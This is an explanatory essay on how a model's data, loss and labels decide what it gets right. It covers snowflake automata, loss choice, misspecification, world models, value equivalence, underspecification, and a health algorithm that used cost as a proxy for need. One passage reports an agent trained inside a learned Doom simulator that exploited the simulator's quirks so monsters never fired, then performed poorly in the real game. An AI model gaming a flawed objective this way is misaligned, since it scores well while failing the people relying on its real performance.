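# What a model measures and what matters: the problem of unmeasured nuances

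## What does it mean to say that a model captures only what was measured?

A model is a simplified description of some part of the world that people use to work out what that part does or will do. Scientists write some models by hand, as equations or rules. Machine learning produces others by having a computer adjust the numbers in a flexible formula until its outputs agree with recorded examples. In both cases, somebody has chosen which aspects of the phenomenon to look at and what counts as agreement. The problem of unmeasured nuances is that the model may be right or wrong about everything else, which can include things people care about a good deal. This has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train and compare AI systems by numerical scores, while much of what they want from those systems, such as honest advice, is hard to put into a number.

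### A rule for snowflakes

*A New Kind of Science* (2002), by Stephen Wolfram, describes a model of snowflake growth simple enough to follow by hand. When a piece of ice joins a growing snowflake, it releases heat, which hinders more ice from forming close by. The model includes this effect and leaves out nearly everything else. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together by a fixed rule. Each cell is a hexagon that is either frozen or empty. A frozen cell stays frozen, and an empty cell freezes at the next step if exactly one of its six neighbours is frozen.

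The crystal starts as a single frozen cell. Each of its six neighbours touches one frozen cell, so all six freeze and make a small solid hexagon. Twelve cells surround that hexagon. The six at its corners touch one frozen cell each and freeze, while the six between them touch two and stay empty for good, since the number of frozen neighbours can only go up. On the next step, three more cells freeze next to each of the six new tips, and the crystal begins to branch.

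Wolfram predicts from this that a growing flake should alternate between tree-like and faceted shapes as its branches spread and then run into each other, and he finds every indication that real flakes do so. He also grants that some of the photographs he prints don't look like any stage of the model. Reiter (2005) is more critical, saying that the rule produces plates and sectors but no overall star or tree-like growth. So the match is only partial even on shape, which the rule is good at capturing. *Modeling Snow Crystal Growth 2* describes a more elaborate model with adjustable parameters that reproduces the basic features of most kinds of flat snowflake.

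Joho the Blog's *[NKS] Wolfram*, a blogger's notes on one of Wolfram's talks, gives how far an arm will grow at a particular temperature as an example of a question that can't be answered with the model. The blogger adds that he doesn't know why, but the reason is in the rule. The tip of a main arm advances one cell per step, so after fifty steps it is fifty cells from the centre at any temperature. Converting that to millimetres at −15 °C requires the width of a cell, the duration of a step, and how each varies with temperature, none of which the rule contains. In his notes to the book, Wolfram suggests that a physical length, which depends on surface energy and diffusion, presumably sets the size of a cell, but that length has to come from outside the rule.

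Physicists have looked for the answer by growing crystals. Ukichiro Nakaya, who made the first artificial snowflakes in 1936, varied the temperature and supersaturation of the air (its excess of water vapour) and charted which forms appeared. *Snow Crystals* (2019) describes growth as remarkably sensitive to temperature. In *A Taxonomy of Snow Crystal Growth Behaviors*, Libbrecht (2023) extended the chart with 206 observations, each giving the shape and size of a crystal on the tip of an ice needle after a known growth time under known conditions. He wants modellers to check their computed crystals against these measurements.

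Wolfram recommends first comparing whole pictures of the model and the system by eye, because he has often seen models that reproduce a few specific numbers but are completely wrong about overall behaviour. He adds that whether a difference between model and system is crucial depends at least in part on the intended use, which seems right. For example, a one-line rule can explain a good deal about why snowflakes are intricate, but someone who wants the length of an arm can't get it from that rule, however closely the pictures match.

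### Target, measure, proxy, label, objective

Tree-like snowflakes make snow fluffy, while plain hexagonal ones make it denser and more slippery. Wolfram notes that the mix of types therefore matters for understanding avalanches. An avalanche service might want to train a model on photographs of fresh snow.

The forecasters care about whether the slope above the village will hold. That is the *target*, what people care about in a situation, whether or not anyone has measured it. The photographs don't show whether the slope will hold, so an observer writes down the percentage of plain hexagons in each one. This percentage is a *measure*, a quantity that people record and use to describe, train or score a system. It is also the *label*, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, and a *proxy*, because the service uses it in place of the slope's stability.

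Training also needs an *objective*, the function that the computer makes as small or as large as it can. Practitioners call it a *loss* when training minimises it and a *reward* when training maximises it. The avalanche service might choose the average, over all photographs, of

(predicted percentage − recorded percentage)²

Both terms refer to the observer's column of figures. The formula does not include the wind, the depth of the snow or the steepness of the slope. These are *unmeasured attributes*, aspects of the target that the measure or the objective does not include, even if someone at the service has recorded them in another file.

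*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett for whether a pattern is real. Dennett drew six different pictures in black and white dots, all showing roughly the same five black bars. Such a picture can be transmitted dot by dot, but if a shorter description will do, it contains a real pattern. On this account, a machine learning model is a more efficient description of how inputs map to labels than the full list of inputs and labels. For the avalanche service, that list consists of photographs and percentages. A model trained on it is a shorter description of those records, though it may hold clues to matters outside them.

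### Three ways of being missing

Something that matters can be absent from a model because nobody recorded it. If the photographs come without the temperature of the cloud the flakes grew in, the model can't learn from temperature directly. But it might still pick up some of that information from the pictures. Nakaya called snowflakes "hieroglyphs from the sky" because his chart lets a reader infer the conditions of a crystal's growth from its shape. A large star suggests about −15 °C, and the amount of side-branching gives an indication of the supersaturation. How much the recorded data reveals about what wasn't recorded is a question for any dataset. It matters most for language models, AI systems that learn by predicting text people have written, because people leave much of what they want unstated but may still show it in how they write.

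Something can also sit in the record and count for little or nothing in the objective. Say the observer did note the arm lengths, in micrometres, and the service changes its loss to

(error in percentage)² + *w* × (error in arm length)²

If *w* is zero, errors in arm length don't affect the model's loss, however large they are. If *w* is 0.01, an error of ten micrometres adds as much to the loss as an error of one percentage point. Someone has to choose *w*, because nothing about the snow determines it. This raises the questions of how far the objective, rather than the data, determines what a model gets right, and what happens to a lightly weighted attribute when training optimises the others very hard. Optimising a proxy past the point where the target stops improving and starts to fall is called *overoptimisation*.

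In other cases, the recorded quantity stands in for something else, as the percentage of hexagons does for the stability of the slope. The column is complete, and the loss gives it full weight. A model could predict the percentage without error, and the forecasters could still be wrong about every slope that gave way for some other reason. This gap between the label and the outcome people had in mind is the hardest to notice, because the data look complete. The same gap can arise wherever human ratings stand in for the quality of an answer, or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) stands in for an ability.

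*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) argues that a trained model used as a measuring instrument needs stability as well as reliable prediction. Stability means that equally acceptable training runs would produce models that agree with each other. Two models might match the observer's percentages equally well and still give different readings of the same new snowfall, and their accuracy wouldn't show which of them measures the share of hexagons.

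These problems have different remedies. A missing weight is easy to add because the figures already exist, but a missing record means someone has to go back and take the measurement. To find out whether a proxy has drifted from its target, people need at least an occasional independent view of the target, which may be what they lacked when they settled for the proxy.

### What makes a model good?

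These gaps count as faults only against some standard for what a model should contain. On one view, a model is better the more accurately and completely it represents its object, and the ideal is a perfect and complete representation. (Philosophers of science often call the object the "target" or "target system", a different use of the word from the one above.) By that standard, the snowflake rule is a poor model. Wolfram himself lists effects it omits: the freezing temperature varies with the curvature of the surface, heat travels at different rates in different directions, currents form in the surrounding vapour, and stresses build up in the crystal. On this view, each omission makes the model worse, regardless of what anyone wanted it for.

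The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that people should judge a model by its adequacy for a purpose. A model is adequate in a particular instance if using it achieves the purpose, so one lucky forecast is enough. Parker also defines a stronger kind of adequacy, for a type of use, which requires that uses of that type be very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. It is adequate in this stronger sense if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it with their usual method and in their usual circumstances, would very likely predict correctly whether the water will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours.

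Adequacy in this sense means that the model jointly suits its object, its user, the method of use, the background circumstances and the goal. A model can therefore stop being adequate without changing, because someone else uses it or the circumstances shift. For the same reason, leaving something out can be a virtue, as when a modeller omits a process to see what difference it makes. American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* (2023) notes that treating a star as a perfect sphere is reasonable for studying how it evolves over billions of years, but questionable for studying how sound waves cross it.

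Parker's view has spread beyond the natural sciences. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) adopts a similar one for the models of social behaviour that theoretical computer scientists build. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extend Parker's view to data, which they regard as representations that a process of inquiry produces and that are fit for some uses but not others.

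Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects to that extension. Using a case from microbiome research, Wallis argues that fitness for purpose can stop being a good evaluative tool when the people who use data are separate from the people who generate them. This separation exists in much of machine learning, which uses text and images that people produced for reasons of their own. It is also unclear whose purpose should count. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that scientific assessment can make room for values only if it considers practical goals as well as the pursuit of knowledge. They present this as progress, but it also means that two people with different goals can rate the same model differently and both be right.

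Judging a model by how well it represents its object avoids some of this. A close likeness would serve many purposes, including unforeseen ones, and Parker agrees that detailed, accurate models are often desirable. This makes the standard attractive for a general-purpose AI system, whose developers cannot list its uses in advance. But it is hard to apply to a trained network, because it can be unclear what the internal parts represent, if anything. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that a network's structure can come to represent an object when theory about that object guides the network's design, and contrasts this with applying a generic design to whatever data are available.

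The purpose-based view is more useful for the problem of unmeasured nuances. Every model omits nearly everything, so an omission is a problem only when the omitted thing is part of the model's target.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the worry about unmeasured nuances becomes an argument whose parts can be checked one at a time.

1. The recorded data, the objective and the form of the model together settle what a fitted model reproduces.
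2. In most situations that people care about, part of the target is missing from the data or the objective: nobody recorded it, the objective gives it little or no weight, or a proxy takes its place.
3. A good score on the objective is compatible with good results on the missing part and with bad ones.
4. Therefore a good score does not by itself guarantee that the model gets the missing part right.
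5. Hard optimisation for an incomplete measure damages the missing part by more than it improves the rest.
6. Therefore hard optimisation for an incomplete measure leaves people worse off by their own lights.

Steps 1 to 4 concern what a score justifies believing. Steps 5 and 6 concern harm and need a separate premise, so a person can accept the conclusion of step 4 and reject that of step 6. For example, the snowflake rule doesn't guarantee anything about arm length, but admiring its pictures has harmed nobody.

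The premises are also open to different challenges. Premise 1 is nearly a truism for a curve drawn through a few points, but it is hard to apply when the recorded data are a large share of everything people have written. Premise 2 fails for a task whose rules are complete, such as winning at chess. Premise 3 is weaker when the missing part is tied to the recorded part, as temperature is to the shape of a large star. Premise 5 depends on whether improving the measured part takes something away from the rest, and on how far the optimisation goes.

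## How does the choice of objective decide what a model gets right?

Fitting a model means searching its possible settings for the ones that make the expected loss as small as possible. Write θ for the settings, f_θ(x) for the model's prediction from an input x, and y for the label. The computer then looks for the θ that minimises

E[ loss(f_θ(x), y) ]

where E is the average over all the cases the model might meet. Nobody has all of those cases, so in practice the computer minimises the average over the recorded examples, and developers check the result on held-out data, examples that they kept back from training. Their view of which errors matter enters through the loss and through the choice of examples. With a different loss, the same records can give a different model, and each model can be the best possible one by its own standard.

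### Five days of snow

Suppose the avalanche service measured 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 centimetres of new snow on five days, and wants a single number as its forecast for days like these. That number is the model's only setting. If the service uses squared error, a guess of 4 gives the lowest possible total loss, 9 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 81 = 104, while a guess of 2 gives 124. If it uses absolute error, the distance between guess and measurement, a guess of 2 gives the lowest total, 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 11 = 14, while a guess of 4 gives 18.

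Minimizing squared error gives the mean and minimizing absolute error gives the median, as lecture slides from CUSO, a network of Swiss universities, also note. Under squared error, a measurement's influence on the guess is proportional to its distance from the guess, so one extreme day can outweigh several ordinary ones. Under absolute error, every day has the same influence regardless of distance, so the loss is lowest where as many measurements lie above the guess as below. If the 13 were 1,300, the mean would rise to 261.4 and the median would still be 2.

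Someone budgeting for snow clearing wants the guess of 4, because five days at 4 centimetres add up to the 20 that fell. The guess of 2 is closer to an ordinary day. A forecaster who mainly fears underestimating could penalize each centimetre of underestimate nine times as heavily as each centimetre of overestimate, and the best guess would be 13. The measurements don't determine which of these losses to use.

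### A straight line through a curve

The objective has a similar effect when the model has more settings but still the wrong shape. Suppose the true relationship is y = x² for x between 0 and 1, with no noise, and the model is a straight line, *a* + *b*x. If squared errors count equally across the whole range, the best line is x − 1/6. If only the points between 0.9 and 1 count, the best line is about 1.9x − 0.902. As the range shrinks towards 1, the best line approaches 2x − 1, the tangent to the curve at x = 1.

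| x | True y | Line x − 1/6 | Size of error | Line 2x − 1 | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1 | 0 |

The line x − 1/6 is off by the same moderate amount at both ends, while 2x − 1 is exactly right at one end and badly wrong at the other. Over the whole range, the average squared error of 2x − 1 is 36 times that of x − 1/6 (1/5 compared with 1/180).

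A straight line is a *misspecified model* here because no choice of its settings can make it match the process that produced the data. If the true relationship had been straight, both weightings would have recovered it. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that the best-fitting line depends on where the inputs lie only when the model is misspecified, and *Models as Approximations II* (2016) uses that dependence to define misspecification.

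*Models as Approximations I* (2014) notes that two studies with the same variables and model can therefore report different slopes if their inputs have different distributions. It also points out that misspecification is harder to notice over a narrow range. Between 0.9 and 1, the line 1.9x − 0.902 is never off by more than about 0.002, so a researcher with data only from that range would have little reason to suspect a curve.

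The econometrician Halbert White gave a general account of where such fits end up in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, in Econometrica (1982). Maximum likelihood is the method of choosing the settings under which the recorded data would have been most probable. White showed that with more and more data it converges to a well-defined limit even when no settings are correct. That limit is the setting with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Lecture notes from Stanford University sketch the reason. If g is the true distribution and f_θ is the model's, then

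E[log f_θ(X)] = E[log g(X)] − KL(g, f_θ)

Maximum likelihood maximizes the left side. The first term on the right doesn't depend on θ, so maximizing the left side is the same as minimizing the divergence.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, describes this as convergence to the best approximation to the truth rather than to the truth itself. "Best" here means best by this particular divergence, and fitting with other losses leads to other limits. White also warned that the limit may not be right about the quantity someone wants to know. For example, fitting a bell curve to the five snowfall figures by maximum likelihood gives a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 4.6. The curve matches the average and spread of the data exactly, but it assigns a probability of about 19% to negative snowfall.

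### Fitting for a decision

A misspecified model has to be wrong somewhere, so people may as well choose where. Suppose y in the curve example is a hazard index, and the avalanche service closes a road whenever y exceeds 0.81, which happens when x exceeds 0.9. If the service relied on the line x − 1/6, it would close the road only when x exceeds 0.977, leaving it open for about three-quarters of the dangerous range. If it used the line 2x − 1, it would close the road when x exceeds 0.905. The second line leads to much better decisions here, even though its average error is far larger. If the service instead closed the road at y = 0.04, the first line would lead to better decisions.

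Operations researchers have built a field, decision-focused learning, around this observation. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an example with two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and the other with a cost that depends on conditions x. An ordinary least-squares line fits the cost data much better than a rival line, but it puts the switch between routes at x = 4, while the rival line correctly puts it near x = 1. Decision-focused learning trains a model on the difference between the cost of a decision and the cost of the best decision in hindsight. This approach also changes which data are worth collecting. In Liu's example, observations near x = 1 are much more informative than those beyond x = 4, where the choice of route is already clear.

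Fitting a model for the decision discards information, because two predicted costs that lead to the same route get the same loss, even if one is much closer to the truth. Liu explains that discarding this information helps when the model is misspecified but makes learning less efficient when the model's form is right. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* that fitting for the decision makes very bad decisions rarer when the model is sufficiently wrong, while maximum likelihood can do better when the model is nearly right. In earlier theory, the advantage switched at the slightest misspecification, which gave practitioners little guidance because their models are always slightly wrong.

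*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated transport problems. All the methods predicted costs with straight-line models, but the true relationship ranged from straight to strongly curved. One method was trained with a loss that matched the decisions it would make. Its decision costs were lower than or comparable to those of a closely competing method, even though the competing method predicted costs more accurately. The gap was more visible when the relationship was curved.

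All of these methods need a formula for how bad a decision's results are. If the formula for the road counts delays to drivers but leaves out the village that depends on the road for supplies, a model trained for the decision will have the same omission.

### When the choice of objective matters less

The examples so far rely on models that are too simple, but modern neural networks are extremely flexible. With a flexible enough model, enough data and a suitable loss, the choice of objective makes much less difference.

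A suitable loss here is a *proper scoring rule*, which assigns a score to a probabilistic forecast. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery define the score so that higher is better, but according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work defines it so that lower is better, like a loss.

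Suppose the chance of snow tomorrow is 70%. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happens. Her expected loss is about 0.61 if she reports 70%, 0.69 if she reports 50%, and 0.76 if she reports 90%, so the truthful report has the lowest expected loss. Absolute error, which worked well enough for a single best guess, is not proper for probabilities, because her expected loss is 0.42 if she reports 70% but only 0.30 if she claims to be certain of snow.

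If the model can express the true distribution and training finds the best settings, any strictly proper scoring rule leads to that distribution as the amount of data grows. The disagreement between squared and absolute error also disappears, because anyone with the whole distribution of snowfall can calculate the mean, the median or the chance of a very heavy day. Language models train on the logarithmic score for the next piece of text, and perplexity, the usual measure of their performance, is the same score on another scale.

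This is the best reply to the worry about objectives, but it applies only to the distribution of the *recorded* variables. Suppose a slope sometimes hides a weak layer of old snow that nobody checks for and that leaves no trace in the records. The slope slides on 60% of days with the layer and never on days without it. The layer is there on a third of days, so a perfect model of the records puts the risk at 20% every day. That is exactly right as a long-run frequency, but the risk on any given day is either 60% or zero. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better scoring rule would help the model tell the two kinds of day apart. If the layer is there on two-thirds of days next winter, the frequency will rise to 40%, and nothing in the inputs will show the change.

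*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about language models used on material that differs from their training data. Standard corrections handle differences that a model can detect in the text. When the differences involve variables that the text doesn't reveal, performance estimates can be too optimistic, and models can stay brittle even after the corrections. Convergence also doesn't show whether the label was the right thing to record.

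### Where a limited model puts its detail

Real models also have limited capacity, so they rarely reach the point where every strictly proper rule gives the same answer. *Rate-distortion theory* is the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, where a description is too short to keep everything about its source. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) summarises the theory in terms of a source of data X, a compressed version Z, and a distortion function d(X, Z) that measures how bad it is to use Z in place of X. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits about X that Z must retain to keep the expected distortion at or below D. Someone has to choose the distortion function from outside the theory, just as someone has to choose a loss.

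The objective can determine which quantities a compression keeps information about. Take two independent quantities with bell-shaped distributions, the first with a variance of 16 and the second with a variance of 1, and measure distortion by total squared error. By a standard result, each bit that the best possible compression uses for such a quantity cuts its expected squared error to a quarter. With two bits available, using both for the first quantity leaves errors of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. Using one bit for each leaves errors of 4 and 0.25, for a total of 4.25. The best compression therefore keeps no information about the second quantity. If the objective instead counts errors in the second quantity 16 times as heavily, the best choice is one bit for each.

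*World models*, which are learned simulations of an environment, are one such case. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from it. They recorded 10,000 runs of random play for each of two video games. The autoencoder reduced each 64-by-64-pixel frame to 32 numbers for a car-racing game and 64 for the shooting game Doom. Its loss combined the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels with a term that limits how much information the list can hold. This stage did not use the games' rewards.

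In Doom, the reconstructed frames included detailed brick patterns on the side walls, which don't matter for playing. In the racing game, they left out tiles on the road, though the player scores by driving over as many as possible. Ha and Schmidhuber say that learning without a task cannot, by definition, pick out what will be useful for that task. Each game had its own autoencoder, so reproducing the bricks did not cause the tiles to be left out. But one would expect both results from a loss that measures pixel error regardless of whether those pixels matter for playing.

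The agent drove well despite the missing tiles. The full version averaged 906 points over 100 races, just above the 900 needed to count as solving the game and higher than any earlier result that Ha and Schmidhuber list. It also used the output of another network, which predicted the coming frames in compressed form. Without that output, the average was 632 and the driving wobbled. The compressed frames evidently kept enough information about the road, even though the pictures rebuilt from them lacked the tiles.

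The Doom model caused more trouble, because Ha and Schmidhuber used it as a replacement for the game and trained the player entirely inside it. In early experiments, the player learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. Random play had rarely produced such situations, so the model was unreliable in them. With very little randomness in the simulation, the monsters didn't fire at all, and players survived for an average of 2,086 time steps out of a possible 2,100. In the real game, the same players lasted 193 steps, slightly worse than random play at 210. With more randomness, players survived for 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as a case of optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

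### Models that keep only what affects value

Ha and Schmidhuber suggested training the autoencoder together with a network that predicts rewards, so that it would concentrate on the relevant parts of the picture. They added that the autoencoder might then need retraining for each new task. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned a similar idea into a precise criterion. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *value* of a state is the total future reward to expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. Planning methods compute values by repeating an update of the form

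new v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

where A is the action that the policy chooses in state s, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them.

Suppose a door leads to a red room, but the model predicts a blue one. If both rooms are worth 5 points, the mistake doesn't affect the update. If a blue room is worth 2, it does, so the model has to get the colour right. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions to the set can shrink the class of equivalent models but never enlarge it, and that with enough of them at most the true model is left. In a world with ten states and two actions, for instance, two independent policies and five independent value functions leave up to 100 dimensions of freedom in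 the table of transition probabilities, while the same policies with ten independent value functions leave none.

Grimm and colleagues also prove that a maximum-likelihood fit can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. As in the straight-line example, the fit trades off errors across everything the model predicts. In experiments on small grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, they restricted the models' capacity and compared the policies produced by planning with each kind of model. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially under tight restrictions.

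The best-known system of this type is MuZero, from the AI company DeepMind, which reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules to plan with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and improved policies, not to reconstruct its observations perfectly. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) says the appeal of such models is that they can ignore everything unrelated to the task.

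These models lose accuracy outside the conditions of their training. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) covers 20 to 30 MuZero agents trained on each of three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. It compares the rewards that the learned models predicted for various policies with the rewards those policies earned. The models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and they became less accurate the further a policy departed from the one that had gathered the data. This limits planning, which aims to find something better than current behaviour. MuZero partly avoids the problem by steering its search towards actions its existing policy already favours, where the model is more reliable. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) likewise describes MuZero as a strong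 baseline for generalising to new situations, with clear room for improvement.

Arumugam and Van Roy connect this with compression by using the error in value updates as the distortion function. They imagine an environment made up of many smaller ones, where the first gives a reward of at most 1, the second at most 1/2, the third at most 1/3, and so on. A standard learner would keep trying to identify all of them. Their method learns the first few and ignores the rest, which loses only a little reward. That seems sensible as long as the rewards reflect what people care about. If something important has a reward of zero because nobody thought to include it, this method drops it first. A model that reconstructs whole images might have kept it by accident, as Ha and Schmidhuber's model kept the bricks.

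Value equivalence builds something close to Parker's adequacy for purpose into the training objective. It works to the extent that the reward reflects the full purpose.

### When the objective leaves the choice open

Sometimes the objective doesn't decide what a model gets right. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Something arbitrary then determines which one it returns. This is almost the reverse of misspecification, where no setting of the model is right.

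D'Amour and colleagues begin with a textbook model of epidemics, which has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.2 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does a β of 0.6 with a D of 2 days. The two versions fit the early case counts equally well, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this model, so its form was exactly right, but their forecasts still differed by orders of magnitude depending on where the fitting procedure started.

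For neural networks, they retrained the same system many times, changing only an arbitrary detail, usually the *random seed*, the number that fixes the network's random starting point and similar choices. Then they ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary held-out score doesn't cover. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also took BiT, a larger model already trained on other images, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times. The stress tests used heavily distorted versions of the ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a set of pictures of everyday objects in varied settings.

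| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

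The 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on distorted ones. The larger model's scores varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast, so greater size and more data did not remove the problem.

Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average. The seed accounts for a spread of only two or three points around the lowered average, so most of the failure is common to all the copies. Underspecification explains the differences between them, which matter most to someone who assumes that two models with the same score are interchangeable.

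Other differences were more troubling. D'Amour and colleagues adapted five versions of the language model BERT, 20 times each, to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models all performed about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. But the correlation between a model's associations of gender with occupation and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Among ten copies of a system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina, accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. A similar test of a skin-condition classifier suggested that the seed could affect how well it worked for some skin types, but D'Amour and colleagues call that evidence exploratory.

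The same thing can happen without a neural network. In one experiment, 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure differed only in which of several closely correlated genetic variants they used. All had similar accuracy on held-out British patients, and that accuracy was only weakly related to their accuracy on patients from other backgrounds (rank correlation 0.135).

Later work has extended the method to training language models from scratch. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs to add to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. The researchers used the runs to study how the starting point and the order of the data affect performance, what the models represent internally and the phases of training. They could also identify outlier runs, which is impossible with a single run per size. Their largest model has 410 million parameters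 (adjustable numbers), far fewer than commercial systems, so it's hard to tell from these runs how much the seed matters in frontier models.

Underspecification is in one respect easier to deal with than misspecification. If fifty models score equally well on the ordinary test, a developer can choose the one that handles pixelated images best without lowering the score. D'Amour and colleagues suggest more generally that requiring a model to behave well in ways like this need not reduce its held-out accuracy. However, the developer first has to think of testing the models on pixelated images.

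## What goes wrong when the recorded outcome stands in for the one that matters?

A developer who tests an image classifier on pixelated photographs knows what each photograph shows. But when the label itself is the problem, as it was for the avalanche service, predictions can match the records on every test and still mislead. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had the inputs, objective and scores of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, as well as records of how ill those patients were.

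### Cost in place of need

The extra care includes dedicated nurses and additional appointments for people with complex health problems. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. They assume that these are the patients with the greatest need, and they rely on an algorithm to find them. The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. It predicts the patient's total medical costs in the following year, which serve as a proxy for need.

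Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The researchers compared each score with the patient's costs and health in the year the score was meant to predict. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions.

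At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate from earlier long-term studies that the gap in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

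They then simulated enrolment without this gap. Starting at the threshold, they replaced healthier white patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation selects people by illnesses already in their records, so it doesn't predict what a retrained algorithm would achieve.

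### Right about the bills

The algorithm predicted its label, cost, well across the range of scores. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Comparing predicted with actual costs, even separately by race, would have revealed little wrong.

The reason is that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If each additional condition added $2,000 to a patient's yearly costs, a Black patient would need about 0.9 more conditions than a white patient to reach the same cost, and therefore the same score. Predicting costs more accurately would not close this gap, because it comes from a difference in the patients' actual costs.

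All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other barriers that can keep people from getting care, such as transport, work, childcare, discrimination and distrust of the health system. Average spending didn't make the problem obvious. Black patients in the sample cost 12% more than white patients on average, which could look generous to someone who didn't know that they had 58% more active conditions.

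More data would not necessarily have helped. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) questions the common view that developers should give a risk model all the information they have. The usual reasoning is that an extra input either improves the predictions or does no harm. But suppose a developer adds each patient's distance from the nearest clinic, and patients who live far away use less care but are no healthier. The new input would improve the cost predictions and move remote patients further down the list.

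### Changing only the label

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way but with different labels, then tested them on held-out patients. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by patients with scores in the top 3%, and the share of those patients who were Black.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
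|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions was almost as good as the cost model at finding patients with high avoidable costs, but the share of Black patients in its top group was nearly twice as high. A hospital choosing between these models by overall accuracy would have had little sign of how much the choice mattered.

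Doctors had the final say on enrolment for most patients, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with the same scores. Picking the patients at those scores who were predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the share to 26.9%.

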